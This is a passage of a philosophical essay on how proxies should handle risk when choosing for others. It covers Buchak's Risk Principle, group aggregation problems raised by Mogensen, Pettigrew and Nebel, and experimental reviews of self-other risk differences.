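| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 |

If his friends and family say that he is risk-neutral, the doctor should choose Treatment 2, which is worth 8 on average, compared with 7.75 for Treatment 1. If they say that he has the risk function r(p) = p², she should choose Treatment 1, which is then worth 7.19, compared with 6.5 for Treatment 2. In either case, she has to assume that he has the same attitude to risk in all kinds of choice, that his friends and family have judged it correctly, and that it won't change.

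Buchak tentatively assumed in 2013 that a person uses the same risk function for everything. Mogensen assumes this for simplicity, and says that if a person's attitude varies with the kind of outcome, a proxy should use the one that applies to the outcome at stake. That seems right, and it means a surgeon can learn little from a patient's investments about which medical risks he would accept. People's attitudes to health risks can also depend on whose health is at stake. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'*, surveyed 1,568 French general practitioners, who said they were more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients'.

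Past choices can be mistakes, so they can mislead us about someone's attitude to risk. A man who has no insurance may be willing to take the risk, or he may have misunderstood the policy. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The methods picked out different choices and gave different answers about which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

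Jonathan Rolison finds that asking people directly how willing they are to take risks shows promise as a measure, but that researchers know little about what produces their answers. Makins is more optimistic, because financial planners and management consultants already measure attitudes to risk. Debrabander points out in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (2023) that Makins's view depends on doctors being able to measure these attitudes reliably.

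Suppose the hospital patient is risk-averse now but will become risk-neutral if he gets Treatment 1 and turns out to have the second ailment. He will then wish the doctor had chosen Treatment 2, and on Cibinel's model he has a complaint of strength 3. Treatment 2 could lead to a complaint of strength 8, but with a lower probability. Which complaint to risk depends on the attitude to risk the doctor uses, and the patient's two attitudes give opposite answers. The simplest solution is to use the attitude he has when the doctor must choose. He would have used it himself if he had been awake, and he would have faced the same possible regret.

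Consent to the particular choice avoids all three problems. If a sister once told her brother "if it's ever a one-in-ten chance against losing four years for certain, gamble", he doesn't need to infer anything. But few people give instructions that precise, so if a rule required them, the default would almost always apply.

Buchak's own wording varies. The Risk Principle requires a proxy to "know" the attitude, but her 2019 paper on climate change, which Mogensen quotes, sets a much weaker condition. There, a proxy may take more than a minimal risk for someone if there is "some reason to think that he would take that gamble himself". Mogensen's summary suggests something in between, that the people affected shouldn't be able to reasonably judge a choice too risky, "given what we know about their risk attitudes".

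A proxy could apply this by choosing what the most risk-averse reasonable person would choose, among those who fit what the proxy knows about the principal. Suppose the brother knows only that his sister is no more cautious than r(p) = p². The gamble is then no worse for her than losing 3.4 years, so he may choose it over a certain loss of 4 years without knowing her exact attitude. This version keeps Buchak's reason for caution because, as far as he knows, he still takes no risk that she could reasonably reject. It also lets the default weaken gradually as he learns more.

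Evidence about similar people can't do as much. If 95% of men of the acquaintance's age and occupation would choose heat, he may still be one of the other 5%. Many philosophers hold that you don't know that your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, and the proxy is in a similar position. She can use such evidence to decide which question to ask first. It might also narrow the range if it showed that practically nobody like him is as cautious as the limit. But it is about what other people have said and done, so acting on it alone doesn't show much respect for his will.

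### Known but unreasonable

A proxy may also know that someone's attitude is unreasonable. Suppose the sister considers only the worst case. She would accept a certain loss of 10 years to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18, whereas someone at the five-to-one limit would give up only about 4.3 years. Buchak leaves open whether her brother should defer to her. Makins notes that people generally have a right to make healthcare choices for themselves that others consider irrational, but says further argument is needed to show that a proxy must make such choices for them. *When uncertainty is a symptom* (Smith, 2023) discusses patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose illness can make uncertainty intolerable.

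If a patient regards such an attitude as part of her illness and disowns it, Makins's repair applies, and the proxy needn't follow it. If she doesn't disown it, a proxy who overrides it acts paternalistically on Groll's account, because he knows her will. Whether he may override it should depend on how he knows it. If she has left an explicit instruction about this choice, he should follow it, for the same reason he would have to let her choose if she were awake. If he has only inferred her attitude from her habits, he can reasonably use the closest reasonable attitude, which is the five-to-one limit, and take the gamble, saving her 8.2 years on average. Doing so is still mildly paternalistic, but extreme habits are weak evidence of a considered attitude, because people who never take a risk may simply have misjudged the odds.

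### How a strict test strengthens the charge

The more a proxy has to know before she can defer, the more often she has to use the default. Imagine 1,000 unconscious patients who face a choice between losing 4 years for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. As before, 80% are risk-neutral and would gamble, and 20% are at the five-to-one limit and wouldn't. Suppose 100 have consented to this very choice, 300 have at least stated a general attitude, and there is good evidence of some kind about 800. The evidence is wrong one time in ten, and the statements are always right.

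| What counts as knowing | Patients the proxy defers to | Risk-neutral patients who get the certain loss | Cautious patients who get the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to this choice | 100 | 720 | 0 |
| A stated attitude | 300 | 560 | 0 |
| Good evidence | 800 | 224 | 16 |

If proxies accept good evidence instead of insisting on a stated attitude, 336 more risk-neutral patients get what they would have chosen, and 16 cautious ones get a gamble that they would have refused. Judged by their own attitudes, each risk-neutral patient wrongly denied the gamble loses 2.2 years, and each cautious patient wrongly given it loses 0.3. These numbers are invented, and worse evidence or a more cautious population would weaken the case for relying on it. But a defender of the strict test has to accept results of this kind, in which proxies deny several hundred people a gamble despite having good reason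 to think they would take it.

The burden would also fall unevenly. A wealthy patient with a lawyer and a talkative family is likely to have his attitude on record, while a person with a severe learning disability may never have been asked about hers. Wellesley and Tumilty (2023), writing about mental healthcare in *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk*, worry that even deference can dull a doctor's curiosity about what patients want. A default that requires no evidence about the patient gives doctors even less reason to be curious. They also mention the "dignity of risk", an idea from Robert Perske's 1972 work on people with disabilities, whose carers protected them so thoroughly that they rarely got to take an ordinary chance. Someone who has lived like that is the least likely to have a known attitude to risk, and a strict version of the Risk Principle would give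 her proxies a reason to keep protecting her in the same way.

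## Does the principle still hold when a proxy chooses for many people or many times?

When a hospital sets a policy for thousands of patients, good and bad luck mostly even out in the total, which a proxy choosing once for one person can't count on. In the opening example, one treatment means a certain loss of 2 years of life and the other a 10% chance of losing 18. Suppose a hospital has to give 1,000 patients the same treatment, and their results are independent. With the gamble, they lose 1,800 years in total on average, compared with exactly 2,000 with the certain loss. The gamble turns out worse only if at least 112 patients lose 18 years, which happens about 11% of the time. With 10,000 patients, it turns out worse about 0.01% of the time.

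The risk doesn't shrink steadily on the way there:

| Patients | Chance that the gamble costs more years in total | Years per patient a five-to-one proxy would give up to avoid the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 30% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.84 |

The proxy in the last column applies the five-to-one attitude to the total number of years the group loses. She picks the certain loss as long as the figure in that column is above 2, so she switches to the gamble at about 400 patients. Ben, the earlier patient who dreads rare disasters, would give up more than she would to avoid the gamble for himself. But if he judged the total for 1,000 patients, he would give up about 1.9 years each, as she would. In a large enough group, it hardly matters where the limit of reasonable caution lies.

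All this depends on the patients' outcomes being independent. If the danger is a hidden defect in the drug that would affect every patient, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 lose 18 years. The cautious proxy would then give up 4.3 years per patient to avoid the gamble, however many patients she had.

That may be why Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about regulating medical uses of AI, treats choosing for many people differently from choosing many times. When people's attitudes to risk are unknown, Zhou says policymakers should maximise expected utility in decisions they make often. In rare decisions, they must avoid risk if many people are affected and have more freedom if few are. A regulator who approves one product for a million people may expose them all to the same defect.

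### Long series of choices

Zhao argues for risk neutrality in general from the fact that independent risks even out over many choices. He imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten and otherwise saves nobody, and the other is certain to save four. Many people would choose the second plan. But if they had to pick one plan for a large number of similar rescues, nearly all of them would pick the first, because it is extremely unlikely to save fewer people overall.

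Few people face the same choice hundreds of times, but Zhao argues that the choices in a series needn't resemble each other. He thinks that if the series is long, the risks are independent, and no single choice has far higher stakes than the rest, anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer always taking the option with the better average outcome. His example of extraordinary risk aversion is someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10.

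It is harder to show that a person should take the gamble she faces now. A moderately cautious person might agree that always gambling is the better plan and still prefer the safe option each time. If she reasons backwards from her last choice, where no later gains can offset a loss, she will play safe there, therefore also in the choice before it, and so on back to the first. She ends up with a series of safe choices that she likes less than the series of gambles. Zhao thinks she should adopt the better plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. He also argues that if a person should follow the rule that would work out best if everyone followed it, the relevant series includes other people's choices as well as her own.

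When a proxy makes many small choices for one principal, it matters whether she applies the cautious default to each choice or to the whole series. Suppose she runs a friend's household, and each appliance she buys comes with the offer of a $2 warranty. Without the warranty, there is a 10% chance that he will have to pay $18 for a repair. A proxy at the five-to-one limit would pay up to $4.29 for one warranty, so if she applies the default to each purchase separately, she buys them all. Over 1,000 purchases, that costs him $2,000. Going without costs $1,800 on average, and even a person at the limit would consider all 1,000 risks together no worse than a certain loss of about $1,930. Since even the most cautious reasonable person would turn down the full set of warranties, she should apply the default to the series.

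However, the argument doesn't meet the objection of the patient who loses 18 years. The friend's savings on nine appliances pay for the repair of the tenth, but other patients' good luck doesn't give the patient back her years. She faces a 10% chance of losing 18 years whether the hospital treats one person or 10,000. Zhao compares his argument to insurance, since an insurer as cautious as its customers can still afford to take on their risks if it has enough customers. But an insurer can use everyone's premiums to compensate the unlucky, whereas a hospital can't transfer years from the 900 patients who lose nothing to the 100 who lose 18 each.

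The appeal to rules doesn't help her either, because a rule that every patient gets the gamble leaves her with the same 10% chance. If she would have refused the gamble for herself, she has the same reason to refuse the rule. She could accept it only if she also cared how long other people live, which is separate from her attitude to risk.

Zhao's own restrictions also leave much of this case open. He concedes that risk neutrality needn't follow when one choice has much higher stakes than the rest, and the loss of 18 years could easily outweigh everything else her brother will decide for her. He also sets aside choices that would break moral rules against imposing risks of harm, so his conclusion may not cover the stranger who applies heat to an injured shoulder. Finally, he assumes that moral value adds up across people, and a hospital that aims for the smallest total loss would disagree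 on this point with one that aims to treat each patient as she would want.

### Respecting each person or judging the total

Suppose all 1,000 patients are at the five-to-one limit, so each would take the certain loss. If a hospital works out what the gamble is worth to each patient and then adds up the results, it gives them all the certain loss. If it instead adds up the years lost in each possible outcome and then applies the same cautious attitude to the totals, it gives them all the gamble. Both methods use the patients' own attitude to risk, but they do the sums in a different order. The order makes no difference for risk-neutral patients, so it rarely troubles people who rely on expected utility.

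Mogensen gives an example with only two people, built from Allais's gambles. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p², and someone has to choose between two gambles for them, E and F, which depend on the draw of one ticket from 100. The last column assumes that $1 million adds 1 to a person's welfare and $5 million adds 2:

| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value to the person |
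|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1M | $5M | $0 | 0.9901 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1M | $1M | 0.0121 |
| F | Afryea | $1M | $1M | $1M | 1 |
| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5M | $0 | 0.02 |

Both people prefer F. Afryea gets her million for certain, and Beom-seok accepts a 1% lower chance of winning anything in exchange for a much larger prize. Yet on every ticket the two gambles give the same total, and differ only in who gets what: the total is 1 on tickets 1 to 89, 3 on tickets 90 to 99, and 1 on ticket 100. A proxy who cares only about how good the outcome is, and who treats people impartially, has no reason to prefer F, whatever attitude to risk she uses.

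Mogensen thinks the reasons behind the Risk Principle clearly favour F. A proxy can justify F, but not E, to each person by that person's own attitude to risk. If she owes them such a justification, she should choose F, but then she can't be a consequentialist, someone who thinks only the value of outcomes matters morally. The Risk Principle covers only choices for one person, so Buchak isn't committed to either answer.

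This isn't a quirk of two gambles. In *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020), Simon Blessenohl proved a similar conflict for people whose attitudes to risk differ. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, showed that it also arises when everyone has the same one. He considers two principles for choosing on behalf of a group:

- If everybody affected rationally prefers one option to another, choose that option.
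- If one option leads to a better outcome than another whatever happens, choose that option.

Each principle sounds hard to deny, but they conflict for people who follow a version of risk-weighted expected utility that requires indifference between options whose outcomes are always equally good. This assumes that two outcomes are equally good whenever they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Nebel shows that the conflict also arises under other theories that allow Allais's preferences.

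Buchak's own device for thinking about groups, the veil of ignorance, doesn't settle it. Nebel applies it to policies with uncertain results by imagining a chooser who knows neither which person she is nor what will happen. In this example, adapted from his, Cat and Dan both have r(p) = p², and two states of the world are equally likely:

| Policy | Welfare of Cat and Dan in state 1 | Welfare of Cat and Dan in state 2 | Value of the distribution in each state | Value to Cat and Dan | Value behind the veil |
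|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| Q | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| R | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Behind the veil, the chooser ranks R best. But P leads to a better distribution than R in both states, by Buchak's own way of valuing distributions, and Cat and Dan would both choose Q over R. The chooser treats the four combinations of person and state as four equally likely lives of her own, so she ignores the difference between a risk that one person runs and an inequality between two people. Nebel concludes that this undermines Buchak's argument for giving the worse off priority. This problem also means that a proxy can't extend the cautious default from one stranger to many just by going behind the veil.

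### One attitude for a whole group

When patients differ and the hospital can treat each one separately, it should ask them, which removes the problem. A climbing party may have to go on or turn back together. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. The leader has to decide for everyone, without time to consult them. All eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn the group back.

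He concludes that when a choice could harm people in a group, the proxy should combine their attitudes into one and give the more risk-averse members extra weight. He suggests doing this with a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose reaching the summit safely is worth 10 and has a 70% chance, a serious injury is worth 0, and turning back is worth 6. The five bold climbers are risk-neutral and value going on at 7. The three cautious ones have r(p) = p² and value it at 4.9. If everybody counts equally, going on is worth 6.2 to the group, so the leader continues. If each cautious climber counts double, it is worth 5.9, so she turns back.

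Pettigrew makes the cautious default less strict. He thinks a policymaker may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous, as long as those people's views get extra weight. He also limits the rule to choices that could harm somebody. For example, he sees nothing wrong with someone booking a holiday with a more cautious friend that might be merely good or might be wonderful, instead of one that is sure to be very good.

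But the pooled attitude protects cautious people less than it seems to, because Pettigrew applies it to the group's total loss. Suppose 80% of the 1,000 patients are risk-neutral and 20% are at the five-to-one limit. On the pooled attitude, the gamble is about as bad for the group as losing 1,825 years, or 1,840 if the cautious patients count double, so all 1,000 get the gamble. A hospital that instead added up how bad the gamble is for each patient would get about 2,300 years and choose the certain loss. It would make the same choice whenever more than about 8% of the patients were at the limit.

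Pettigrew knew that his rule could override a preference everyone shares. He replied that this is true of any plausible decision theory if the goal is the greatest total. Mogensen objects that Pettigrew relies on a requirement to respect people's attitudes to risk, and such a requirement can't sensibly permit a choice that everyone rejects because of those attitudes. Mogensen doesn't claim that overriding people's preferences is always wrong.

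In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew (2023) answers by separating the ends of a moral choice from the means. Utilitarianism settles how good each outcome is, but not which attitude to risk to use in pursuing good outcomes. Nor does it settle whose beliefs to use. If two people have the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise, a utilitarian who acts for them both has to decide whose probabilities to use, and she can't decide that by considering total welfare. On this view, she must justify to people the attitude she uses, not the choice she makes with it.

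In Pettigrew's example, Asa and Bea are both risk-averse. One option gives each of them 2 for certain, and the other gives one of them 5 and the other 0, depending on the stock market. Both prefer the certain 2, but the proxy takes the gamble because it is sure to produce a total of 5 instead of 4. If they object, she can reply that "you were not considering the same decision problem I was", since they were considering their individual payoffs and she was considering the total.

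Mogensen finds this defence weak in the case of Afryea and Beom-seok. The proxy can say that she used their shared attitude to risk and that no alternative ranked above E. But E and F rank equally on any attitude to risk, so her answer doesn't show that she paid attention to theirs. He adds that if all reasonable attitudes serve the good equally well, a strict consequentialist has no reason to privilege the attitudes of the people affected. The reason to do so must come from some ideal of respect, and an ideal worth having would also require her to choose F.

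Mogensen's argument seems stronger for proxies. Asa's proxy is supposed to ask what Asa would get, so she can't defend her choice by saying she was answering a different question. Pettigrew's answer suits someone with her own goal, such as a philanthropist trying to do as much good as possible with her money. She isn't acting on Asa's instructions, but she still needs some attitude to risk. Adopting the attitude of the people she affects is fairer than using her own, even if that isn't the same as choosing as they would. A hospital falls between the two, since it has a duty to each patient and a budget for all of them.

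### People who may never exist

Buchak applies the cautious default to each future person, because nobody knows what attitudes to risk future people will have. She concludes that a decision should be very cautious if its largest effects fall on a large group of future people. She thinks any reasonable way of combining many people's attitudes would give this result. Her conclusion is why she prefers the precautionary climate policy in the earlier example.

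Pettigrew uses his version of the rule to challenge longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve it. In his model, the best future lasts a billion years, with 10 billion people living at any time in extraordinary happiness. The worst lasts as long and is equally extreme in its misery. He measures value in years of life at the highest level of happiness:

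| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation can make extinction slightly less likely, which raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. On average this does enormous good, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years. But with r(p) = p^1.5, much milder than the five-to-one function, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. The donation then does more harm than good, and Pettigrew's proxy should prefer to support a peaceful and painless end to humanity.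 Since most people are risk-averse, and probably will be in future, he thinks the pooled attitude would plausibly lead everyone, even people who are risk-neutral, to this conclusion.

He doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of value or their consequentialism. The conclusion is also sensitive to how good the happy future would be. With this risk function, the ranking reverses if that future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the model assumes, for instance because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give.

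The shape of the risk function matters even more than how risk-averse it is. The function r(p) = p^1.5 raises the weight of the miserable future by only half, but it cuts the weight of the happy one by a factor of more than 300, because it heavily discounts very unlikely benefits. Ben's function multiplies the weight of the worst cases by 30 but cuts the weight of the happy future by less than a third. For him, the happy future still has more than twice the weight of the miserable one, so he would want to prevent extinction. The person in Pettigrew's model, who is far less afraid of rare disasters, reaches the opposite conclusion.

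Mogensen has a more basic objection. To respect each person's attitude to risk, a proxy has to work out what each option is worth to that person. The proxy can't do this for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, because that person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they were never born. Their risk-weighted expected welfare is therefore undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. The total welfare in each outcome is still well defined, so Pettigrew can do his calculation. But judging options by these totals fails to respect Afryea and Beom-seok.

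A proxy might try to avoid this problem by counting only people who are certain to exist, but then the rule gives little guidance about the distant future. She could instead treat non-existence as a welfare level of zero, as some philosophers do. Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist has a level of welfare, any more than a height or a weight.

A subtler idea is to ask what an option would be worth to each person if a given population existed, add up the answers for that population, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen takes a counterexample to this from Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, everyone has r(p) = p², and a dash means that the person doesn't exist:

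| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3, gamble G | State 3, gamble H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The gambles differ only in state 3, where H adds Csaba with a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so the proxy uses the actual totals of 4, 10 and 10, and G is worth 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same three people, so she must first work out what an even chance of either state is worth to each of them. It is worth 2.5 to Afryea, 2.5 to Beom-seok and 0.25 to Csaba. She uses the sum, 5.25, for both states in place of their actual totals, which are 10 or more, so H is worth 4.56. Adding a life worth living to one outcome makes the gamble look much worse because the proxy now counts the risk to Afryea and Beom-seok, which she could ignore when the two states had different populations.

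Mogensen knows of no rule that both respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't. Someone could still be cautious about humanity's future for other reasons, but she couldn't justify her caution as something she owes future people as their proxy. The objection is weaker for the near future. Many of the people whom a climate policy will affect over the next fifty years are already alive, so they exist whichever policy a government adopts. The Risk Principle applies to them as it does to any other strangers, but it's unclear whether it can guide choices for their great-grandchildren, who may be different people under each policy.

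## How do people in fact take risks for others?

Buchak presents both halves of the Risk Principle as rules that people already follow when choosing for someone else. Psychologists have compared people's choices for themselves with their choices for others since the late 1960s, and the 2008 financial crisis drew more economists to the question. If most people were cautious when choosing for strangers, these experiments should show it.

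In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between a sure amount and a gamble, such as £5 for certain or a 20% chance of £25, once for herself and once for another person, often a stranger in the same study. Other experiments ask one group to choose for themselves and a second group to choose for others. Some pay out the money, and some only ask participants to imagine the stakes. In *Risk-taking on behalf of others*, Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020) had each participant decide both for herself and for another person, and used three methods to measure how much risk she would take.

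Researchers report the gap between choosing for others and choosing for oneself as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If people's scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that about 56% of those choosing for others are more cautious than the average person choosing for themselves, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

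### What the reviews found

Pavel Atanasov combined 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. He reports in his abstract (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*) that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves (d = 0.15). The difference was larger when the choice involved possible losses (d = 0.33). When people could only gain, the difference was close to zero, and they were slightly less cautious for others (d = −0.06).

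Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, collected 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall gap (0.009, towards more risk for others). But the average hides differences between kinds of choice:

| Kind of choice | Effects | How people chose for others, compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 riskier |
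| Medical | 15 | 0.27 more cautious |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.16 riskier (borderline) |
| Money, losses only | 12 | 0.26 more cautious |
| Money, mostly gains with a possible loss | 18 | No difference (0.02 more cautious) |

According to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025), the third review, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found an average effect of 0.10, but effects of −0.66 to −0.78 in studies that asked people to imagine high-stakes situations. Polman and Wu also found that people accept less risk for others in medical choices, so the negative effects probably indicate more caution when choosing for others, and the positive average probably indicates a small shift towards risk.

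The reviews' results differ mainly because they average different mixtures of studies. Atanasov covered research from before 2012. Batteux and colleagues added many later experiments, and 54 of their 78 effects concern money, where people on average choose alike for themselves and others. By their figures, people would be about 0.13 more cautious for others in a collection that was half medical and half financial, which is close to Atanasov's average. Neither average is a good guide to how a given proxy will behave, because both depend on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run.

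The reviews also sort losses differently. Atanasov compares choices with any possible loss to choices with none. Batteux and colleagues put investments, which can gain or lose money, in a separate group and found no gap there. Their other loss categories show caution, but all 12 effects for pure losses come from choices about money, and all 7 for losses with a chance of a gain come from medical choices, such as taking a treatment to recover from an illness. So it is hard to tell whether people are more cautious for patients because of the possible loss or because the choice is medical.

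Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. All the relationship studies use or adapt one set of scenarios. All the medical choices are hypothetical. The gap in medical choices was larger when the same people chose for themselves and for others (0.31) than when separate groups made the two kinds of choice (0.23), perhaps because participants guessed what the experimenter expected. When Batteux and colleagues corrected for studies that might be missing from the literature, the overall gap moved to 0.09 in the direction of caution, which could still be due to chance.

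Most experiments recruit students or members of the public, who rarely choose for others as part of a job. Mayiwar tested 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders, with imaginary choices about pensions, layoffs and salaries. Participants rated how much they preferred a risky plan to a safe one on a scale from 1 to 9. The advisers averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for a client, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other three experiments, participants chose for themselves or a colleague, and the two averages differed by 0.05 or less. These experiments were too small to reliably detect a gap like Atanasov's, but they would almost certainly have detected one as large as Polman and Wu report for high-stakes scenarios.

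### Losses or worse outcomes?

Buchak's cautious default gives extra weight to worse outcomes, whether or not they are losses. Someone who turns down £5 for a 20% chance of £25 can't lose money but may end up with nothing, so a proxy who follows the default should take the £5 for a stranger. If people shared the intuition behind the default, they would choose more cautiously for others than for themselves over gains as well as losses. For gains, Atanasov found no such caution, and Batteux and colleagues found a slight tendency to take more risk for others.

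The same team tested larger sums in *Do We Become More Cautious for Others*. In the first experiment, 120 people made imaginary choices involving either £5 to £100 or £50,000 to £1 million. Every sure amount equalled the gamble's average payoff. For example, one choice was between £200,000 for certain and a 20% chance of £1 million. Anyone even slightly risk-averse would prefer the sure amount, provided each extra pound is worth no more to her than the last, so a proxy who follows the cautious default would never gamble for a stranger. Participants gambled for a stranger 34% of the time, compared with 29% for themselves.

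In a second experiment, researchers paid 276 people according to some of their own choices and the choices another participant made for them. The sums were smaller, at most £50. Participants again took more risk for others than for themselves when gains were at stake (d = 0.22), and no less when losses were. When the researchers combined the two experiments, people took more risk for others in the groups with larger sums, where a cautious proxy should have been most careful.

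Carelessness could also explain these results. A participant who clicked at random would gamble half the time, so if people are less careful when the money isn't theirs, their choices for others will drift from 29% towards 50%, which looks like a willingness to take risks. The researchers consider this explanation less plausible than their others. Every pair of options had the same average, so a drift towards 50% could reflect either carelessness or risk neutrality. An experimenter could separate the two by offering gambles whose averages are clearly better or worse than the sure amount. A risk-neutral chooser would accept the good ones and refuse the bad ones, while a careless one would do neither consistently.

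Even the caution over pure money losses supports Buchak less than it appears to. People choosing for themselves often gamble to avoid a certain loss. If they gamble less for others, they may be moving only towards risk neutrality, whereas Buchak's default requires the most risk-averse reasonable attitude.

The best evidence for a shared cautious intuition comes from medicine. *Do We Become More Cautious for Others* cites earlier work in which people deciding for somebody else were more likely to choose a treatment that would avoid a painful or deadly illness, and more likely to refuse a treatment that carried a risk of death. They intervened in the first case and held back in the second, which suggests they were avoiding the worst outcome however it might come about, not just trying not to cause harm. This fits Buchak's rule better than anything in the financial experiments, but death is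 also a loss, so we can't tell whether people were avoiding worse outcomes or avoiding losses.

Buchak's default is meant mainly for strangers, but the medical studies mostly concern people whom the chooser knows. Batteux and colleagues found only four effect sizes from medical studies of choices for strangers. On average these showed as much caution as the eleven for relatives, friends and other people the chooser knew, but they varied too much to rule out chance. Atanasov likewise found clear caution when the chooser and the recipient had a reciprocal relationship (d = 0.33) and no clear caution otherwise (d = 0.11).

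### Why people choose differently for others

One explanation is that risks feel less frightening when someone else will bear them. People's choices for themselves often depend on dread or hope, so a proxy who feels these less strongly should choose closer to risk neutrality. Since people usually avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, she would take more risk for others than for herself over gains, and less over losses. Batteux and colleagues found this pattern in choices about money. In *Dissociable Neural Processes Underlying Risky Decisions for Self Versus Other*, participants were bold when the chance of winning was high and cautious when it was low, but only when choosing for themselves.

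Other researchers think that proxies want to avoid blame. Atanasov argues that they try to minimise blame for losses and care less about credit for gains. In *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk*, Lu, Shang and Li reason that someone who picks a sure gain can take credit for it, while someone who picks a sure loss has to answer for it. They therefore expected people to choose sure gains more often for others than for themselves, and sure losses less often. On their account, a proxy who fears blame sometimes gambles to avoid a sure loss that she would have accepted for herself.

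A third account holds that responsibility for another person's welfare makes people careful, especially when a lot is at stake. The table shows what each explanation implies for choices about money:

| | Sure gain or gamble | Sure loss or gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker emotion | More risk for others | Less risk for others |
| Blame, as Lu, Shang and Li describe it | Less risk | More risk |
| Responsibility | Less risk | Less risk |
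| Buchak's cautious default | Less risk, down to none | Less risk, down to none |
| Average result in Batteux and colleagues | Slightly more risk | Less risk |

The average result fits the idea that people feel weaker emotion when they choose for others, but the results of the experiments with larger sums don't. Participants in those experiments were cautious about losses when choosing for themselves, so weaker emotion should have made them take more risks for others, yet it didn't. Mayiwar asked municipal leaders how calm or aroused they felt. The leaders were calmer when choosing for a colleague than for themselves (3.8 out of 9, compared with 4.6), but they were equally willing to take risks. If weaker emotion were enough to change people's choices, it should have changed theirs.

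Responsibility alone doesn't explain the results either, because larger sums made people take more risk for others, not less. Having to answer to someone seems to matter more. Batteux and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. In another, by Eriksen and Kvaløy, choosers knew that the other person would learn what they had done, and they took less risk with that person's money than with their own. Batteux and colleagues found too few such studies to combine. Still, accountability might help explain why people are cautious in medicine, where they expect to be held responsible, but not in anonymous games for small sums.

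If fear of blame makes proxies cautious, a critic could say that their caution protects them rather than the principal. But Buchak's argument relies on complaints about too much risk, and Atanasov's proxies behave as though they expected such complaints. They do so mainly when a loss is possible, which is a problem for Buchak's argument. People may also blame proxies for different things than they should.

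People may also make the choices for others that they think society would approve of. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, tested this idea with scenarios about physical safety, where most people value caution. According to *Gain–loss situation modulates neural responses to self–other decision making under risk*, participants were more cautious for a friend than for themselves about taking caffeine pills, but bolder for the friend about going to a concert with an attractive man. An earlier study found no difference when the choice was more serious, such as whether to live with someone. On this account, people use whatever attitude their society admires in that area of life, so philosophers cannot appeal to a general rule of caution.

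*Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (2019) offers a less generous explanation of caution on others' behalf. If a gamble is good on average, refusing it for someone else can be a way to deny them a benefit. A behavioural experiment in *Dissociable Neural Processes* fits this explanation, because generous participants made similar choices for themselves and others, while more selfish ones did not. If that pattern is general, the people who care most about others are not especially cautious on their behalf.

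How people learn the odds also affects the risks they take for others. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people were more cautious for others over gains when they learned the odds through experience, but not when they also read a description of them. This is a problem for the view that such caution reflects a moral rule, because a rule about what proxies owe to strangers shouldn't depend on whether the proxies have read the odds.

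### Predicting a choice and making it

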